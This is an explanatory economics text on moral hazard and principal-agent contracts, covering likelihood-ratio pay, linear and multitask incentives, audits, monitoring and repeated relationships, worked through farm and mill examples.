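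Azevedo and Wolff (2025), in *Broad Validity of the First-Order Approach in Moral Hazard*, compute the best contracts for agents of this kind when effort can take any value. In their main example, the agent has $50,000 and a job that produces about $100,000, give or take $50,000. Like a stock option, the contract pays nothing below a threshold, and pay rises in a straight line above it. When the agent has poor alternatives, the threshold is close to the output the principal wants. The agent may then be tempted to give up altogether, and a contract designed only to prevent slight slacking would not stop him. When he has better outside offers, the principal has to pay him more, and the threshold moves down. Agency costs are significant in all their numerical examples.

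Enough wealth removes the rent, but it may not reduce the risk premium much. Suppose the agent is risk-averse, and an extra dollar is worth 1/W^γ to him when his wealth is W. Azevedo and Wolff explain that the pay needed to compensate him for a given effort then grows like W^γ, while the risk premium grows like W^(2γ − 1). If γ is ½, an agent who is 100 times as rich needs 10 times as much pay for the same effort but roughly the same risk premium, so the premium becomes a minor part of the cost of employing him. If γ is 1, the logarithmic utility that economists often assume, the two grow in proportion and the premium never becomes minor.

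### Why pay can fall as output rises

When only two harvests are possible, the obvious contract pays a bonus for the better one, but the best contract can be strange when there are more than two.

Suppose dry and wet years are equally likely, and no court will accept evidence about the rain. In a dry year the field yields 80 if things go well and 20 if they don't. In a wet year it yields 150 or 90. Care raises the chance of things going well from 40% to 80% in either kind of year, so it still adds 24 on average. The best contract for the risk-averse tenant with savings is then

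| Harvest | Chance with care | Chance without care | Tenant's pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 30% | −7.5 |
| 80 | 40% | 20% | 20.6 |
| 90 | 10% | 30% | −7.5 |
| 150 | 40% | 20% | 20.6 |

A tenant who brings in 80 gets 20.6, and one who brings in 90 pays a fine. The landlord would rather have the 90, but it is three times as likely to come from a neglected field as from a tended one, while 80 is twice as likely to come from a tended one. (A neighbour's harvest would also help her here, since it reveals the weather.)

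For a choice between two levels of effort, the general condition in Holmström's lecture is

1/u′(s(x)) = λ + μ[1 − f₀(x)/f₁(x)]

Here s(x) is the pay for output x, and u′ is the value to the agent of one more unit of money. The chance of x is f₁(x) with high effort and f₀(x) with low effort. The participation and incentive constraints determine the constants λ and μ. The left side rises with pay, so pay rises with the likelihood ratio f₁/f₀, and output affects pay only through this ratio.

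The principal thus pays as if she were using the results to infer whether the agent made an effort. Holmström finds this surprising because the principal already knows that he did, having designed the contract to ensure it. She pays this way because she has to set the payments before he decides whether to make an effort, and rewarding results that are much more likely with effort gives him the most incentive for the least risk.

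*Moral Hazard in LTI Dynamics* (2026) makes the statistics explicit for a system that the agent steers over time. The principal runs a hypothesis test on the system's path and pays different amounts depending on whether it looks like high or low effort. The payment for a path that looks like low effort is generally a fine. If the contract cannot include fines, that payment is zero, and the agent's utility from passing the test must equal the extra cost of high effort, adjusted for delay, divided by the difference in his chances of passing under high and low effort. This ratio has the same form as k/d in the landlord example.

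A risk-neutral agent who can't pay a fine is an extreme case. If he chooses only between working and not working, the principal can put the whole reward on the single outcome with the highest likelihood ratio. Dütting and colleagues give an example with two levels of effort. Doing nothing yields 0, working at a cost of 1 yields 1 or 7 with equal chance, and working at a cost of 2 yields 7 five times out of six and 1 otherwise. The best contract pays 3 for a 7 and nothing otherwise, which leaves the principal 3.5 out of a first-best surplus of 4. If she paid the agent a fixed share of output, she could keep only 3. Dütting and colleagues also warn that optimal contracts are often hard to interpret and sensitive to small errors in the assumed probabilities.

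Contracts in which pay falls as output rises have a more practical defect, because a tenant with a harvest of 90 would be paid more if he burned 10 of it. If he can secretly destroy or hide part of the crop, the landlord must never pay him less for a larger harvest. In the example she would have to pay the same for 80 and 90, which doubles the risk premium, from 1.5 to 3 for a tenant with r = 0.03. The problem doesn't arise if higher output is always stronger evidence of effort, which much of the literature assumes.

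The principal may also need evidence of something besides hard work. Chade and Swinkels (2025), in *Initiative*, study an agent who must both work hard and choose a risky project over a safe one, which tends to produce middling results. They give conditions under which the principal should therefore reward extreme results more and middling results less than if she cared only about effort.

### Very large, very rare fines

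If pay should depend on evidence of effort, a principal might look for results that are almost conclusive. James Mirrlees showed in 1975 how far a principal could take this idea. Suppose the measured result follows a normal distribution, or bell curve, and effort raises its average by one standard deviation. Effort lowers the agent's utility by 10 units. The principal pays a flat wage, with a penalty if the result falls below some cutoff.

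| Cutoff, in standard deviations below a diligent agent's average | Chance that a diligent agent falls below it | Chance that an idle agent does | Penalty needed, in utility | Diligent agent's expected penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 74 | 1.7 |
| 3 | 0.13% | 2.3% | 467 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 7,586 | 0.2 |

An idle agent is 7 times as likely as a diligent one to fall below the first cutoff, and 43 times as likely to fall below the last. As the cutoff moves down, the penalty grows enormously, but the diligent agent's expected penalty shrinks towards zero, and so does the extra pay he needs for facing it. The principal can come as close to the first best as she likes but can never reach it, so this problem has no best contract.

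Holmström calls the example extremely unrealistic. It requires an agent whose utility can fall without limit and a principal who can push it down that far. Azevedo and Wolff set a minimum payment partly because best contracts so often fail to exist without one. Limited liability costs the principal a rent when her agent is risk-neutral, but here it gives the problem a sensible solution.

### The linear model

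Real incentive pay is often much simpler than any of these contracts. Salespeople earn commissions, and tenant farmers pay rent with a share of the crop. Holmström attributes the difference to the models so far, which let the principal fine-tune pay in endless ways but give the agent almost no way to respond. Near the end of the month, a salesperson who gets a bonus for reaching a monthly target has a reason to hold back sales until the next month if she is still far from the target or has already passed it. With a commission, one more sale earns her the same amount however much she has already sold.

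*Aggregation and Linearity in the Provision of Intertemporal Incentives* (Holmström and Milgrom, 1987) studies an agent who acts many times and can adjust to what has happened. The principal may base pay on the whole history, but pay in the best contract depends only on how often each kind of event occurred, with a fixed amount for each occurrence. The result requires that the agent's dislike of a given gamble doesn't change as he gets richer, and that effort costs him money. Past luck then doesn't affect how he weighs his remaining choices, so the principal has no reason to change his incentives. With frequent small shocks, the problem reduces to a single choice of effort with normally distributed noise, and the principal needs to consider only linear contracts, which exclude Mirrlees's enormous fines.

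Other assumptions also lead to linear pay. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent* (2018), Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels let the agent gamble with output in ways that don't change its average. Under an option-like contract, an agent near the threshold would gamble, because he shares the gains but not the losses. If he is risk-neutral and cannot pay a fine, a linear contract earns the principal the most. Alex Edmans and Xavier Gabaix obtain linear contracts without normal noise or a constant dislike of risk, again provided that effort costs the agent money. For a given level of effort, the agent's share in their model doesn't depend on the noise.

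In the simplest version of Holmström and Milgrom's model, output x is effort e plus noise with variance v. Effort costs the agent ce²/2, and the principal pays him αx + β. Output is all that she wants from him, with no second task for the contract to neglect. With constant risk aversion r, he values the contract at

αe + β − ce²/2 − rα²v/2

so he chooses e = α/c. The two parties' combined surplus is

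α/c − α²/(2c) − rα²v/2

and it is largest when

α = 1/(1 + rcv)

With this share, the surplus is α/(2c), compared with 1/(2c) in the first best, so a fraction 1 − α of the first-best surplus is lost. The principal sets β so that the agent just breaks even and earns no rent, so the principal bears the whole loss.

For example, let x be the amount by which the harvest's value exceeds the average for a neglected field, and let c = 0.02 and r = 0.05. The first-best effort is then 50, which yields a surplus of 25.

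| Standard deviation of the harvest | Tenant's share | Effort | Surplus | Lost to risk | Lost through lower effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 50 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 91% | 45 | 22.7 | 2.1 | 0.2 |
| 20 | 71% | 36 | 17.9 | 5.1 | 2.0 |
| 40 | 38% | 19 | 9.6 | 5.9 | 9.5 |
| 80 | 14% | 7 | 3.4 | 2.9 | 18.7 |

In the first row, the landlord sells the tenant the harvest for 25. With a standard deviation of 40, the same sale would require a risk premium of 40, more than the whole surplus. She gives him a smaller share instead, and most of the loss then comes from work he no longer does. At a standard deviation of 80, the risk premium is lower than at 20, but only because his pay is close to a fixed wage, so a small risk premium does not mean that hidden effort causes little loss.

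The solution is also what the landlord would choose if she could see the tenant's effort and his effort cost parameter were c(1 + rcv) instead of c. *Optimal Project Management* (2026) derives a similar equivalence for a project that unfolds over time and may fail. A principal who can't see a risk-averse manager's effort acts as if she could see it but it cost him more. She asks for less effort and tolerates less failure, so she abandons some projects she would have completed if she could see his effort.

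## How information, audits and repetition lower the cost

So far, the principal has chosen only the payments, and what she can observe has been fixed. If she can also buy information, she should minimize the sum of what she spends on it, the rent or risk premium, and the value of any output she gives up.

### Buying a better test

Suppose the landlord pays her tenant according to a test of his work. Careful tenants pass it 80% of the time and careless ones 40%, the same as their chances of a good harvest. If care costs him 10 and he has no savings, he again gets a bonus of 25 and a rent of 10. With a better test, careful tenants still pass 80% of the time, but careless ones pass only 20% of the time. The bonus falls to 16.67 and the rent to 3.33, so she would pay up to 6.67 for the better test.

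The rent depends only on the effort cost k and the ratio of the two pass rates. If L is a careful tenant's chance of passing divided by a careless tenant's,

rent = k/(L − 1)

The better test raises L from 2 to 4. The landlord could also get there by running the old test twice and paying only a tenant who passes both times, provided that the errors in the two tests are independent. Each further test doubles L again. If every extra test costs 2, her choice looks like this:

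| Extra tests | L | Rent | Spending on tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| 1 | 4 | 3.33 | 2 | 5.33 |
| 2 | 8 | 1.43 | 4 | 5.43 |
| 3 | 16 | 0.67 | 6 | 6.67 |

She buys one extra test and puts up with a rent of 3.33. The rent would disappear only if a careless tenant could never pass. (Buyers of AI output face a similar choice about how much of it to inspect, and some people work less hard when someone checks on them, which the model leaves out.)

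The figure of 6.67 applies only if she would have paid for care under the old test. Suppose care adds 24 to the harvest but costs the tenant 14. Under the old test she would have to pay 28 for it, so she does without. Under the better test she pays 18.67, so the test is worth 5.33 to her. The better test is worth the most, 8, when care costs the tenant 12, because she would then only break even by paying for it under the old test. Once care costs the tenant 18, the better test is worth nothing to her.

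A principal can also choose how finely to grade performance. In *Optimal incentive contract with endogenous monitoring technology*, Li and Yang (2020) model a principal who sorts performance data into categories and pays according to how much information they carry. She merges categories that are equally good evidence of effort, because separating them would cost money without making incentives cheaper. The 2018 version of the paper shows that as data processing gets cheaper, she uses finer information and pays the agent less on average.

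### When a signal is worth using

Even a very poor signal can help. Suppose the landlord goes back to paying by the harvest but adds an inspector, who passes 60% of tended fields and 50% of neglected ones, regardless of the harvest. If she pays the tenant who has no savings only when the harvest is good and the field passes inspection, the rent she leaves him falls from 10 to 7.14.

A risk-averse tenant with savings (r = 0.05) used to receive 20.6 after a good harvest and pay a fine of 7.5 after a poor one. His best contract is now

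| | Inspector passes the field | Inspector fails it |
|---|---|---|
| Good harvest | 21.3 | 18.0 |
| Poor harvest | −3.5 | −9.5 |

His pay now depends partly on an unreliable inspector, yet his risk premium falls from 2.5 to 2.3.

Holmström (1979), in *Moral hazard and observability*, proved the general result for a risk-averse agent. A signal that costs nothing can improve the contract if and only if it is informative about effort. It is uninformative if the probability of output x and signal y, given effort a, splits into two factors:

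f(x, y, a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort then affects the signal only through output. For example, the signal might be a guess about the tenant's effort by someone who knows only the size of the harvest.

Suppose the principal bases pay on an uninformative signal. For each size of harvest, she could replace the payment that varies with the signal with a fixed one that gives the agent the same average utility. His incentives would not change, because his effort doesn't affect the odds of the signal once the harvest is known. But a risk-averse agent will accept a fixed payment that is smaller than the average of the uncertain one, so the principal would save money.

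The principal can improve a contract that ignores an informative signal. For at least one size of harvest, some reading of the signal is relatively more likely when the agent has worked. After that harvest, she can pay slightly more for that reading and less for the others, keeping average pay for a diligent agent the same. This strengthens his incentive in proportion to the change, while the cost of the added risk grows only with the square of the change and is therefore tiny when the change is small enough. She can then narrow the gap in pay between good and poor harvests, which saves more than the added risk costs.

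The result depends on the agent's dislike of risk. Harris and Raviv (1979) found that monitoring gains nothing when the agent is risk-neutral, since the principal can sell him the harvest. If he is risk-neutral but has no savings, a signal helps only if it gives her an outcome with a higher L to reward. Inspecting only after poor harvests would not help her with such a tenant, because she already pays the tenant nothing in those cases. With the risk-averse tenant, it would provide about nine-tenths of the benefit of inspecting every field, with a fifth of the inspections. Holmström noted that firms often investigate only bad results and suggested that the savings from fewer investigations must often make up for the lost information.

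Chaigneau, Edmans and Gottlieb report in *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* that researchers have judged the efficiency of chief executives' pay by looking for informative signals that the contracts ignore. I think an ignored signal is weak evidence of inefficiency by itself. Holmström proved only that a free signal has some value, and he warned that the value could be negligible. The inspector saves the landlord about 0.2 on an expected harvest of 88, so she may do better without him once she pays his wages.

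### Comparing information systems

Small errors in a good measure can be expensive. Suppose a clerk records the harvest incorrectly one time in ten. He records a good harvest for 74% of careful tenants and 42% of careless ones. The rent of a tenant without savings rises from 10 to 13.1, and the risk premium of the risk-averse tenant nearly doubles, from 2.5 to 4.7.

Frøystein Gjesdal (1982) and Grossman and Hart (1983) proved that errors of this kind never make effort cheaper to secure. A principal with the accurate record could copy any contract based on the clerk's record by adding random errors like his. She could then replace each resulting lottery over payments with a guaranteed payment that the agent values equally, which would cost her no more. A more informative system therefore never raises the agency cost if it is free.

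This ranking, devised by the statistician David Blackwell, leaves many pairs of information systems unranked. One inspector may be good at spotting total neglect and another at spotting small lapses, and neither's report is a scrambled copy of the other's. Kim (1995), in *Efficiency of an Information System in an Agency Model*, ranks more systems by comparing how widely their likelihood ratios vary. If two systems' ratios have the same average, effort is cheaper to secure with the system whose ratios are more spread out. The inspector who spots small lapses can therefore be the better choice when small lapses are the only temptation that matters.

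Under the approximation used for the risk-averse tenant, a single number is enough to compare sources of information. Each result has a ratio, which is its probability without care divided by its probability with care. If V is the variance of this ratio when the tenant is careful, his risk premium is rk²/(2V). V is 1 for the harvest and 0.53 for the clerk's record. Comparison is harder in other cases, and *Auditing Policies and Information Systems in Principal-Agent Analysis* points out that even Kim's ranking can seldom compare two auditing policies.

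### Audits of reported costs

An audit can also uncover what the agent knew before he signed. Without audits, the miller pays a rent of 8 to a farmer whose cost is 2 a tonne, so that he won't claim it is 4. Suppose she can pay 2 to find out his true cost, and a court will fine him P if he lied. If she audits a claim of high costs with probability a and orders q tonnes from a farmer who makes it, a low-cost farmer expects to gain only 2q − aP by lying, so that is all the rent she has to pay him. She never audits a claim of low costs, because a high-cost farmer gains nothing by making one.

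| Fine | Chance of an audit after a high-cost claim | Tonnes from high-cost farmer | Low-cost farmer's rent | Miller keeps on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No audits | 0% | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 100% | 4 | 4 | 21 |
| 8 | 100% | 4 | 0 | 23 |
| 12 | 94% | 5.7 | 0 | 24.0 |
| 24 | 49% | 5.8 | 0 | 24.5 |
| 120 | 10% | 6.0 | 0 | 24.9 |
| 1,200 | 1% | 6.0 | 0 | 24.99 |

Once the fine is large enough to eliminate the rent, deterrence depends on the chance of an audit times the fine, a times P, so a fine ten times as large allows audits about a tenth as often. Laffont and Martimort assume that each increase in the chance of an audit costs more than the last. In their model, the principal first audits more often as the fine rises, because each audit deters more, and then less often once the rent is gone. Nobody lies under the best contract, so nobody pays the fine, and the principal may as well set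 it as high as she can. Her agency cost approaches zero only as the fine grows without limit.

The miller also has to carry out audits that she knows will find nothing. Only high-cost farmers claim high costs, so after hearing the claim she would rather save the 2 that an audit costs. But if farmers expect her to skip the audit, the low-cost ones will lie. If she cannot commit to auditing, she ends up auditing some claims at random, and some low-cost farmers falsely claim high costs.

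If the law lets the principal take back only what an agent gained by lying, rare audits no longer deter lying, because an agent who escapes the audit keeps his gain and one who is caught is no worse off than if he had been honest. To remove the whole rent, she must audit every claim of high costs. In the example, doing so is worthwhile, and she keeps 24.

Laffont and Martimort use the same model to explain debt. A lender who can't see a borrower's profits asks for a fixed repayment and investigates, through a costly bankruptcy, only when the borrower says he can't pay. A threat to refuse the next loan can replace the audit, but the lender must then sometimes turn down a project worth financing.

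### Why the largest fine is rarely the best

The audits resemble Mirrlees's enormous fines for very bad results. Let R be a careless agent's chance of falling below the cutoff for a fine, divided by a careful agent's. The careful agent's expected penalty is then k/(R − 1), which has the same form as the rent under a bonus. If results follow a bell curve, R grows without limit as the cutoff falls, so the expected penalty approaches zero and the principal can get very close to the first best. Stole's *Lectures on the Theory of Contracts* (1993) sketches the proof for effort that can take any value, and Mirrlees's *The Theory of Moral Hazard and Unobservable Behaviour* (1999) gives conditions under which the result holds.

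Those conditions are fragile. Suppose hail ruins one field in a thousand, however well the tenant looks after it. With a cutoff four standard deviations below a careful tenant's average, hail raises his expected penalty from 0.2 to 7.8, because it accounts for nearly all the careful tenants who fall below the cutoff. The landlord does best with a cutoff a little less than three standard deviations below that average, where the expected penalty is still about 1.1.

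Mistaken audits cause similar trouble if the farmer is risk-averse. Suppose 1% of audits of honest farmers wrongly result in a fine. With a fine of 120 and a 10% chance of an audit, an honest farmer has one chance in 1,000 of losing 120. With a fine of 1,200 and a 1% chance of an audit, he has one chance in 10,000 of losing 1,200. His expected loss is the same, but its variance is about ten times as large, so he will want more pay to accept the risk.

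Fines usually have to stay well below this level because agents have limited wealth and the law restricts penalties. A farmer who owns 50 can't pay 1,200. Laffont and Martimort note that a court must first be able to establish the breach, and can then rarely take more than the agent has. Common-law courts also tend to refuse to enforce a penalty out of all proportion to the interest it protects.

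With more data, the principal can get close to the first best using less severe penalties. In *Monitoring with Rich Data*, Frick, Iijima and Ishii show that as data about the agent's action accumulate, a contract with only two wages approaches the first best as fast as any contract can, provided the principal sets a lenient cutoff for the higher wage.

### Spreading rewards over many seasons

One harvest is weak evidence of a tenant's care, but a long relationship gives the landlord much stronger evidence. Over 25 seasons, a tenant who is always careful has only a 0.6% chance of fewer than 15 good harvests, and one who is always careless has only a 3.4% chance of 15 or more.

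Radner (1985), in *Repeated Principal-Agent Games with Discounting*, uses periodic reviews of this kind. The principal pays the efficient wage until the next review. If the agent fails it, both behave for a while as they would in a single season, then start again. No court is needed, because if the principal underpays, the agent responds by pursuing only his short-term interest. Radner proves that if both sides care enough about the future, they can get as close as they like to an efficient outcome. Patience doesn't guarantee this, because repeating the inefficient single-season arrangement forever is also an equilibrium. Periodic reviews also let an agent who is far ahead slack off until the next one.

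With a court to enforce a long-term contract, Laffont and Martimort can calculate the remaining cost. Suppose each season counts δ times as much as the one before, and the risk-averse tenant and the landlord expect to deal with each other forever. The agency cost per season is then

(1 − δ) × the agency cost in a single season

If δ is 0.9, the cost per season falls from 2.5 to 0.25. A good harvest must still make the tenant 25 units of utility better off than a poor one, but the landlord can spread this difference over the rest of the tenant's life, at 2.5 a season. Because good and bad luck average out over the seasons, the whole relationship costs no more than one isolated season.

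Spreading rewards and punishments over several seasons requires a tenant who stays after a long run of bad luck, when his promised pay has fallen below what he could get elsewhere. In a relationship of two equally important seasons, the agency cost is 5 if the landlord treats them separately and 3.75 if she can spread the rewards and punishments across both. If the tenant can leave after the first season, the agency cost is 4.75, because she has to impose the whole punishment for a poor first harvest at once. She must also prevent him from saving in secret, because the best contract makes him want to save, and a tenant with hidden savings has less to fear from a poor harvest.

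Sugaya and Wolitzky (2025), in *Non-Recursive Dynamic Incentives*, find that when both sides are patient, the principal gains little by keeping the results to herself until the review. Pooling the results of many seasons makes the test more accurate but also requires larger rewards and punishments, and the two effects roughly cancel out.

Repetition doesn't reduce the miller's loss of 5 a season if her farmer's cost never changes, because there is no variation between seasons to average out.

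### Rivals and neighbours

The miller can reduce that loss by finding a second farmer. Suppose she needs only one supplier, and each farmer's cost is 2 or 4 with equal probability, independently of the other's. She buys 8 tonnes from a low-cost farmer if there is one, and 4 tonnes from a high-cost farmer otherwise. A low-cost farmer now gains less from claiming high costs, because he will probably lose the order to his rival. She keeps 26 on average, compared with 28.5 if she knew both costs, so the agency cost is 2.5 instead of 5. Each additional farmer halves the agency cost again.

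The agency cost would disappear if the principal could choose from an unlimited number of farmers who could all do the job and did not agree to claim high costs. But a principal who chose her agent for rare knowledge may have no other candidates.

When effort is hidden, a principal can judge it better by comparing agents. If drought hits a whole valley, a neighbour's harvest helps the landlord tell bad weather from bad farming. Under a linear contract, if the correlation between the two harvests is ρ, she should subtract ρ times the neighbour's harvest from the tenant's own before applying his share. This multiplies the variance he faces by 1 − ρ².

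| Correlation with neighbour's harvest | Tenant's share | Surplus | Agency cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 9.6 | 15.4 |
| 0.5 | 45% | 11.4 | 13.6 |
| 0.8 | 63% | 15.9 | 9.1 |
| 0.95 | 87% | 21.6 | 3.4 |

Comparing a tenant's harvest with a neighbour's helps little unless the two have very similar luck. The cost reaches zero only if they share all their luck, and every field has some bad luck of its own. If they share none, a contest between them only exposes each tenant to the other's luck. Stole explains that comparison is useful only when one agent's results are informative about another's effort. Comparison also gives the tenants a reason to agree to work less, or to damage each other's crops.

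### Bonds

A tenant with savings can in effect pay his fine in advance by posting a bond, a deposit he loses if the harvest is poor. If he deposits 10 in spring and the landlord offers the usual bonus of 25, he stands to gain or lose the same amounts as under the earlier contract with a fine of 10, so he takes care and earns no rent.

The tenants who earn the largest rents are the ones who can't afford a bond, and borrowing doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a tenant with no savings borrows the 10 for the bond and can repay only after a good harvest. A lender who trusts him to take care will ask for 12.5 back. That cuts the tenant's reward for a good harvest from 25 to 12.5, which is too little to make care worthwhile. A lender who foresees this will ask for 25, leaving the tenant nothing, so the bond has to come from money the tenant would otherwise keep.

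Even a tenant with enough savings to post a bond must trust the landlord, or a court, not to call a good harvest poor so that the landlord can keep the money. The bond also does not remove the risk premium if the tenant is risk-averse.

A job that pays more than the agent could earn elsewhere can substitute for a bond, because even an agent without savings can lose the job. But the extra pay is a rent, and the principal can recover it only by charging the agent for the job when he starts, which requires savings.

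## When the measure misses part of the job

So far the landlord has wanted only a larger harvest. Suppose now that the crop is wine grapes and she also cares about their quality. She can weigh the grapes in front of witnesses, but no court will rule on how they taste. Better scales and a longer record of past weights won't help her with quality.

### Tasks that compete for attention

The tenant would rather work four days a week than sit idle, but he minds each day beyond the fourth more than the last. A week of T days costs him 5(T − 4)²/2. If he spends n days on quantity and m days on quality, the crop is worth

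20√(nm)

so it is worthless if he neglects either. In the first best he works six days, three on each task. The crop is then worth 60, the landlord pays him 10 for the extra days, and she keeps 50.

On a flat wage he works four days. He doesn't care how he divides them, so he spends two on each task, as she asks, and her crop is worth 40. If she adds even a small bonus for weight, he spends every day on quantity and delivers a heavy load of worthless grapes. She does best with the flat wage, and her agency cost is 10.

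Holmström and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, prove that the best linear contract for a job like this is a flat wage, even if the agent doesn't mind risk. They offer this as an answer to an old puzzle, which is why so many contracts contain no incentives even when a good measure is available. Home renovation contracts rarely reward finishing on time, although anyone can check the date and delays are common. Contracts for commercial buildings often do, and Holmström and Milgrom think the reason is that commercial buyers can specify and check the quality of the work. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores argue along the same lines, fearing that teachers will drop whatever the tests leave out, such as curiosity and creative thinking. (Experiments with workers have tested how far effort shifts in this way, and the rewards that developers use to train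 AI systems are also measures that can miss part of the job.)

Usually the competition between tasks is less fierce. Suppose that each extra unit of effort on the measured task draws k units away from the other task. If a unit of effort is worth b₁ on the measured task and b₂ on the other, the principal gains only b₁ − kb₂ from each unit that she pays for. Her best rate of pay is

α = (b₁ − kb₂) / [1 + rcv(1 − k²)]

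where r is the agent's risk aversion, c his effort cost and v the variance of the measure, as in the linear model with one task. The rate falls as the unmeasured task becomes more valuable or competes more closely with the measured one. It reaches zero when kb₂ = b₁, even if the scales never err. If work on one task makes the other easier, k is negative, and she should pay more for weight than weight alone is worth.

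Laffont and Martimort reach a different conclusion because their agent does nothing without an incentive, and their principal has some measure of both tasks. If one measure becomes noisier, the principal is more likely to give up on that task and reward only the other. Their example is a professor whose research is easier to assess than her teaching. By their reasoning, a university that can accept mediocre teaching should reward research, whereas Holmström and Milgrom's model suggests a plain salary if good teaching is essential and professors will do some of it without an incentive.

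### The size of the loss

Most measures count several tasks in the wrong proportions rather than missing one altogether. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. If the agent is risk-neutral, only the distortion matters, and a short calculation gives its cost.

Let a₁, a₂ and so on be the agent's efforts on each task, beyond what he would do for a flat wage. A unit of effort on task i adds fᵢ to the principal's benefit and gᵢ to the measure. The agent's cost is half the sum of the squared efforts. If he receives s for each unit of the measure, he chooses aᵢ = s·gᵢ. Writing f·g for f₁g₁ + f₂g₂ + …, the surplus is

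s(f·g) − s²(g·g)/2

which is largest when s = (f·g)/(g·g). It then equals (f·g)²/[2(g·g)]. In the first best the agent would choose aᵢ = fᵢ, for a surplus of (f·f)/2. The fraction that survives is therefore

(f·g)² / [(f·f)(g·g)] = cos²θ

where θ is the angle between f, the list of what the principal values, and g, the list of what the measure counts. The fraction lost is sin²θ. Fixed pay can hold the agent to his participation constraint, so the principal bears the whole loss.

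In a simple example, two tasks are equally valuable, with f = (1, 1), but the measure counts only the first, so g = (1, 0). In the first best, the agent puts one unit of effort into each task, which produces a benefit of 2 at a cost of 1. Under the best contract, he puts one unit into the first task and none into the second, which produces a benefit of 1 at a cost of ½. The surplus falls from 1 to ½, and the share lost equals the squared sine of the 45-degree angle between f and g.

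| What the measure counts (task 1, task 2) | Angle | Best pay per unit | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 0° | 1 | 0% |
| 1, ½ | 18° | 1.2 | 10% |
| 1, 0 | 45° | 1 | 50% |
| 1, −½ | 72° | 0.4 | 90% |
| 1, −1 | 90° | 0 | 100% |

In the last two rows, the agent can raise the measure by damaging the second task. Mild distortion loses little of the surplus. A measure that gives the second task half its proper weight loses a tenth of it. If a job has many equally valuable tasks and the measure counts some of them correctly and misses the rest, the fraction of surplus lost equals the fraction of tasks missed.

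This agent has savings and doesn't mind risk, and the measure contains no noise. In the one-task model, the landlord could have sold such an agent the harvest and lost nothing. Here, a sale based on the measure would give him only the benefit the measure counts, and she would keep the rest. *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks* (Budde, 2006) shows that if he dislikes risk, noise multiplies the remaining surplus by a further 1/[1 + rv/(g·g)]. With rv = 1 in the example above, only a quarter of the first-best surplus would remain.

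The formula assumes that work on one task doesn't affect the cost of work on another. Budde shows that when it does, the relevant angle is between the efforts the contract produces and the first-best efforts, adjusted for costs. If two tasks are equally valuable, only the first is measured, and there is no noise, the loss becomes (1 + k)/2, where k is how much work on one task raises the marginal cost of the other.

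| k | Best pay per unit | Surplus lost |
|---|---|---|
| −½ (the tasks help each other) | 1.5 | 25% |
| 0 | 1 | 50% |
| ½ | ½ | 75% |
| Close to 1 (they compete one for one) | Close to 0 | Close to 100% |

Surplus here means what incentives could add over a flat wage. In the bottom row, which is the grapes example, they can add almost nothing.

### Changing the job instead of the pay

A principal who can't improve the measure may still be able to reassign tasks or change who owns the assets. If a landlord owns a vineyard, strong pay for this year's crop encourages the tenant to exhaust the vines. If the tenant owns it, he bears any fall in its value, without a court having to measure it. He may then take too much care of the vines and too little of the crop, so Holmström and Milgrom conclude that he should also have strong incentives for output. But he now bears the risk that the price of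 the land will change. Ownership by the agent is therefore more suitable when the agent isn't too risk-averse, the asset's value is fairly stable, and output is easy to measure. The model fits the fast-food chains of the time, whose franchisees kept at least 90% of sales after royalties, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentives.

The principal can also divide the work between two people. Holmström and Milgrom find that she should put the tasks that are easiest to measure into one job, with strong incentives, and the rest into another.

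When a landlord can measure every task, giving them all to one tenant may be cheaper. Suppose a tenant without savings tends two grain fields, and care costs him 10 on each and raises the chance of a good harvest from 40% to 80%. Separate bonuses would leave him a rent of 10 per field. Laffont and Martimort show that she should pay him only if both harvests are good. A bonus of 41.67 is then enough and leaves him a total rent of 6.67. The advantage can reverse if work on one task makes the other harder. If the tenant is risk-averse (r = 0.05) but has savings, and the second field costs him 15 because the first has tired him, the risk premium is 11.25 for both fields, compared with 2.5 for one, so she may prefer to have him tend only one.

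The principal can also look for an agent who already cares about what she can't measure. Chaigneau and Sahuguet (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, find that firms do best to hire managers whose preferences lean towards the poorly measured parts of the job. Chaigneau, Edmans and Sahuguet (2026), in *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers*, apply the idea to companies that pursue both profit and social impact. Because impact is harder to measure, investors may gain from a manager who cares about it more than they do.

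### Facts that only a court cannot see

Sometimes both parties know what the measure misses, but a court does not. Suppose the miller and the farmer sign a contract in winter, and by spring both know whether a tonne will cost the farmer 2 or 4. The miller would like the full-information terms, 8 tonnes for 16 if the cost is low and 6 tonnes for 24 if it is high, but no judge can tell what the true cost is.

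Laffont and Martimort's scheme of paired reports to the court gets round this. These terms would work:

| | Miller reports low | Miller reports high |
|---|---|---|
| Farmer reports low | 8 tonnes for 16 | 8 tonnes for 30 |
| Farmer reports high | No grain, and farmer pays 1 | 6 tonnes for 24 |

The farmer does better to report the cost truthfully, whatever the miller reports. If the cost is low, honesty lets him break even instead of losing 1 when she reports low, and make 14 instead of 12 when she reports high. If the cost is high, he loses 1 instead of 16 when she reports low, and breaks even instead of losing 2 when she reports high. Since he will be honest, she should be too. Honesty earns her 32 instead of 18 if the cost is low, and 18 instead of 1 if it is high.

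The miller therefore keeps 25 on average, compared with 20 when only the farmer knows his cost. The farmer breaks even in both cases, so he needs no risk premium and has no reason to walk away in spring.

A simpler rule would cancel the trade whenever the reports differ. Honest reports would still be an equilibrium, but so would both reporting high when the cost is low. The farmer would then make 12 and the miller 18, and the miller would go along because contradicting the farmer would leave the miller with nothing. The offer of 30 for 8 tonnes removes this equilibrium by giving the farmer a reason to report the true cost.

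The scheme is fragile because it relies on penalties that both parties would want to cancel. Suppose the cost is low, but the farmer reports high while the miller reports low. The contract then rules out any trade, although 8 tonnes would create a surplus of 32. If the two cancel the contract and share that surplus equally, the farmer ends up with 15 instead of 0, so he gains by lying. No other terms between the two of them can fix this. As long as they would share such gains equally, a low-cost farmer must end up at least 7 better off than a high-cost one, the same gap as without a contract. A risk-averse farmer would then need a risk premium again.

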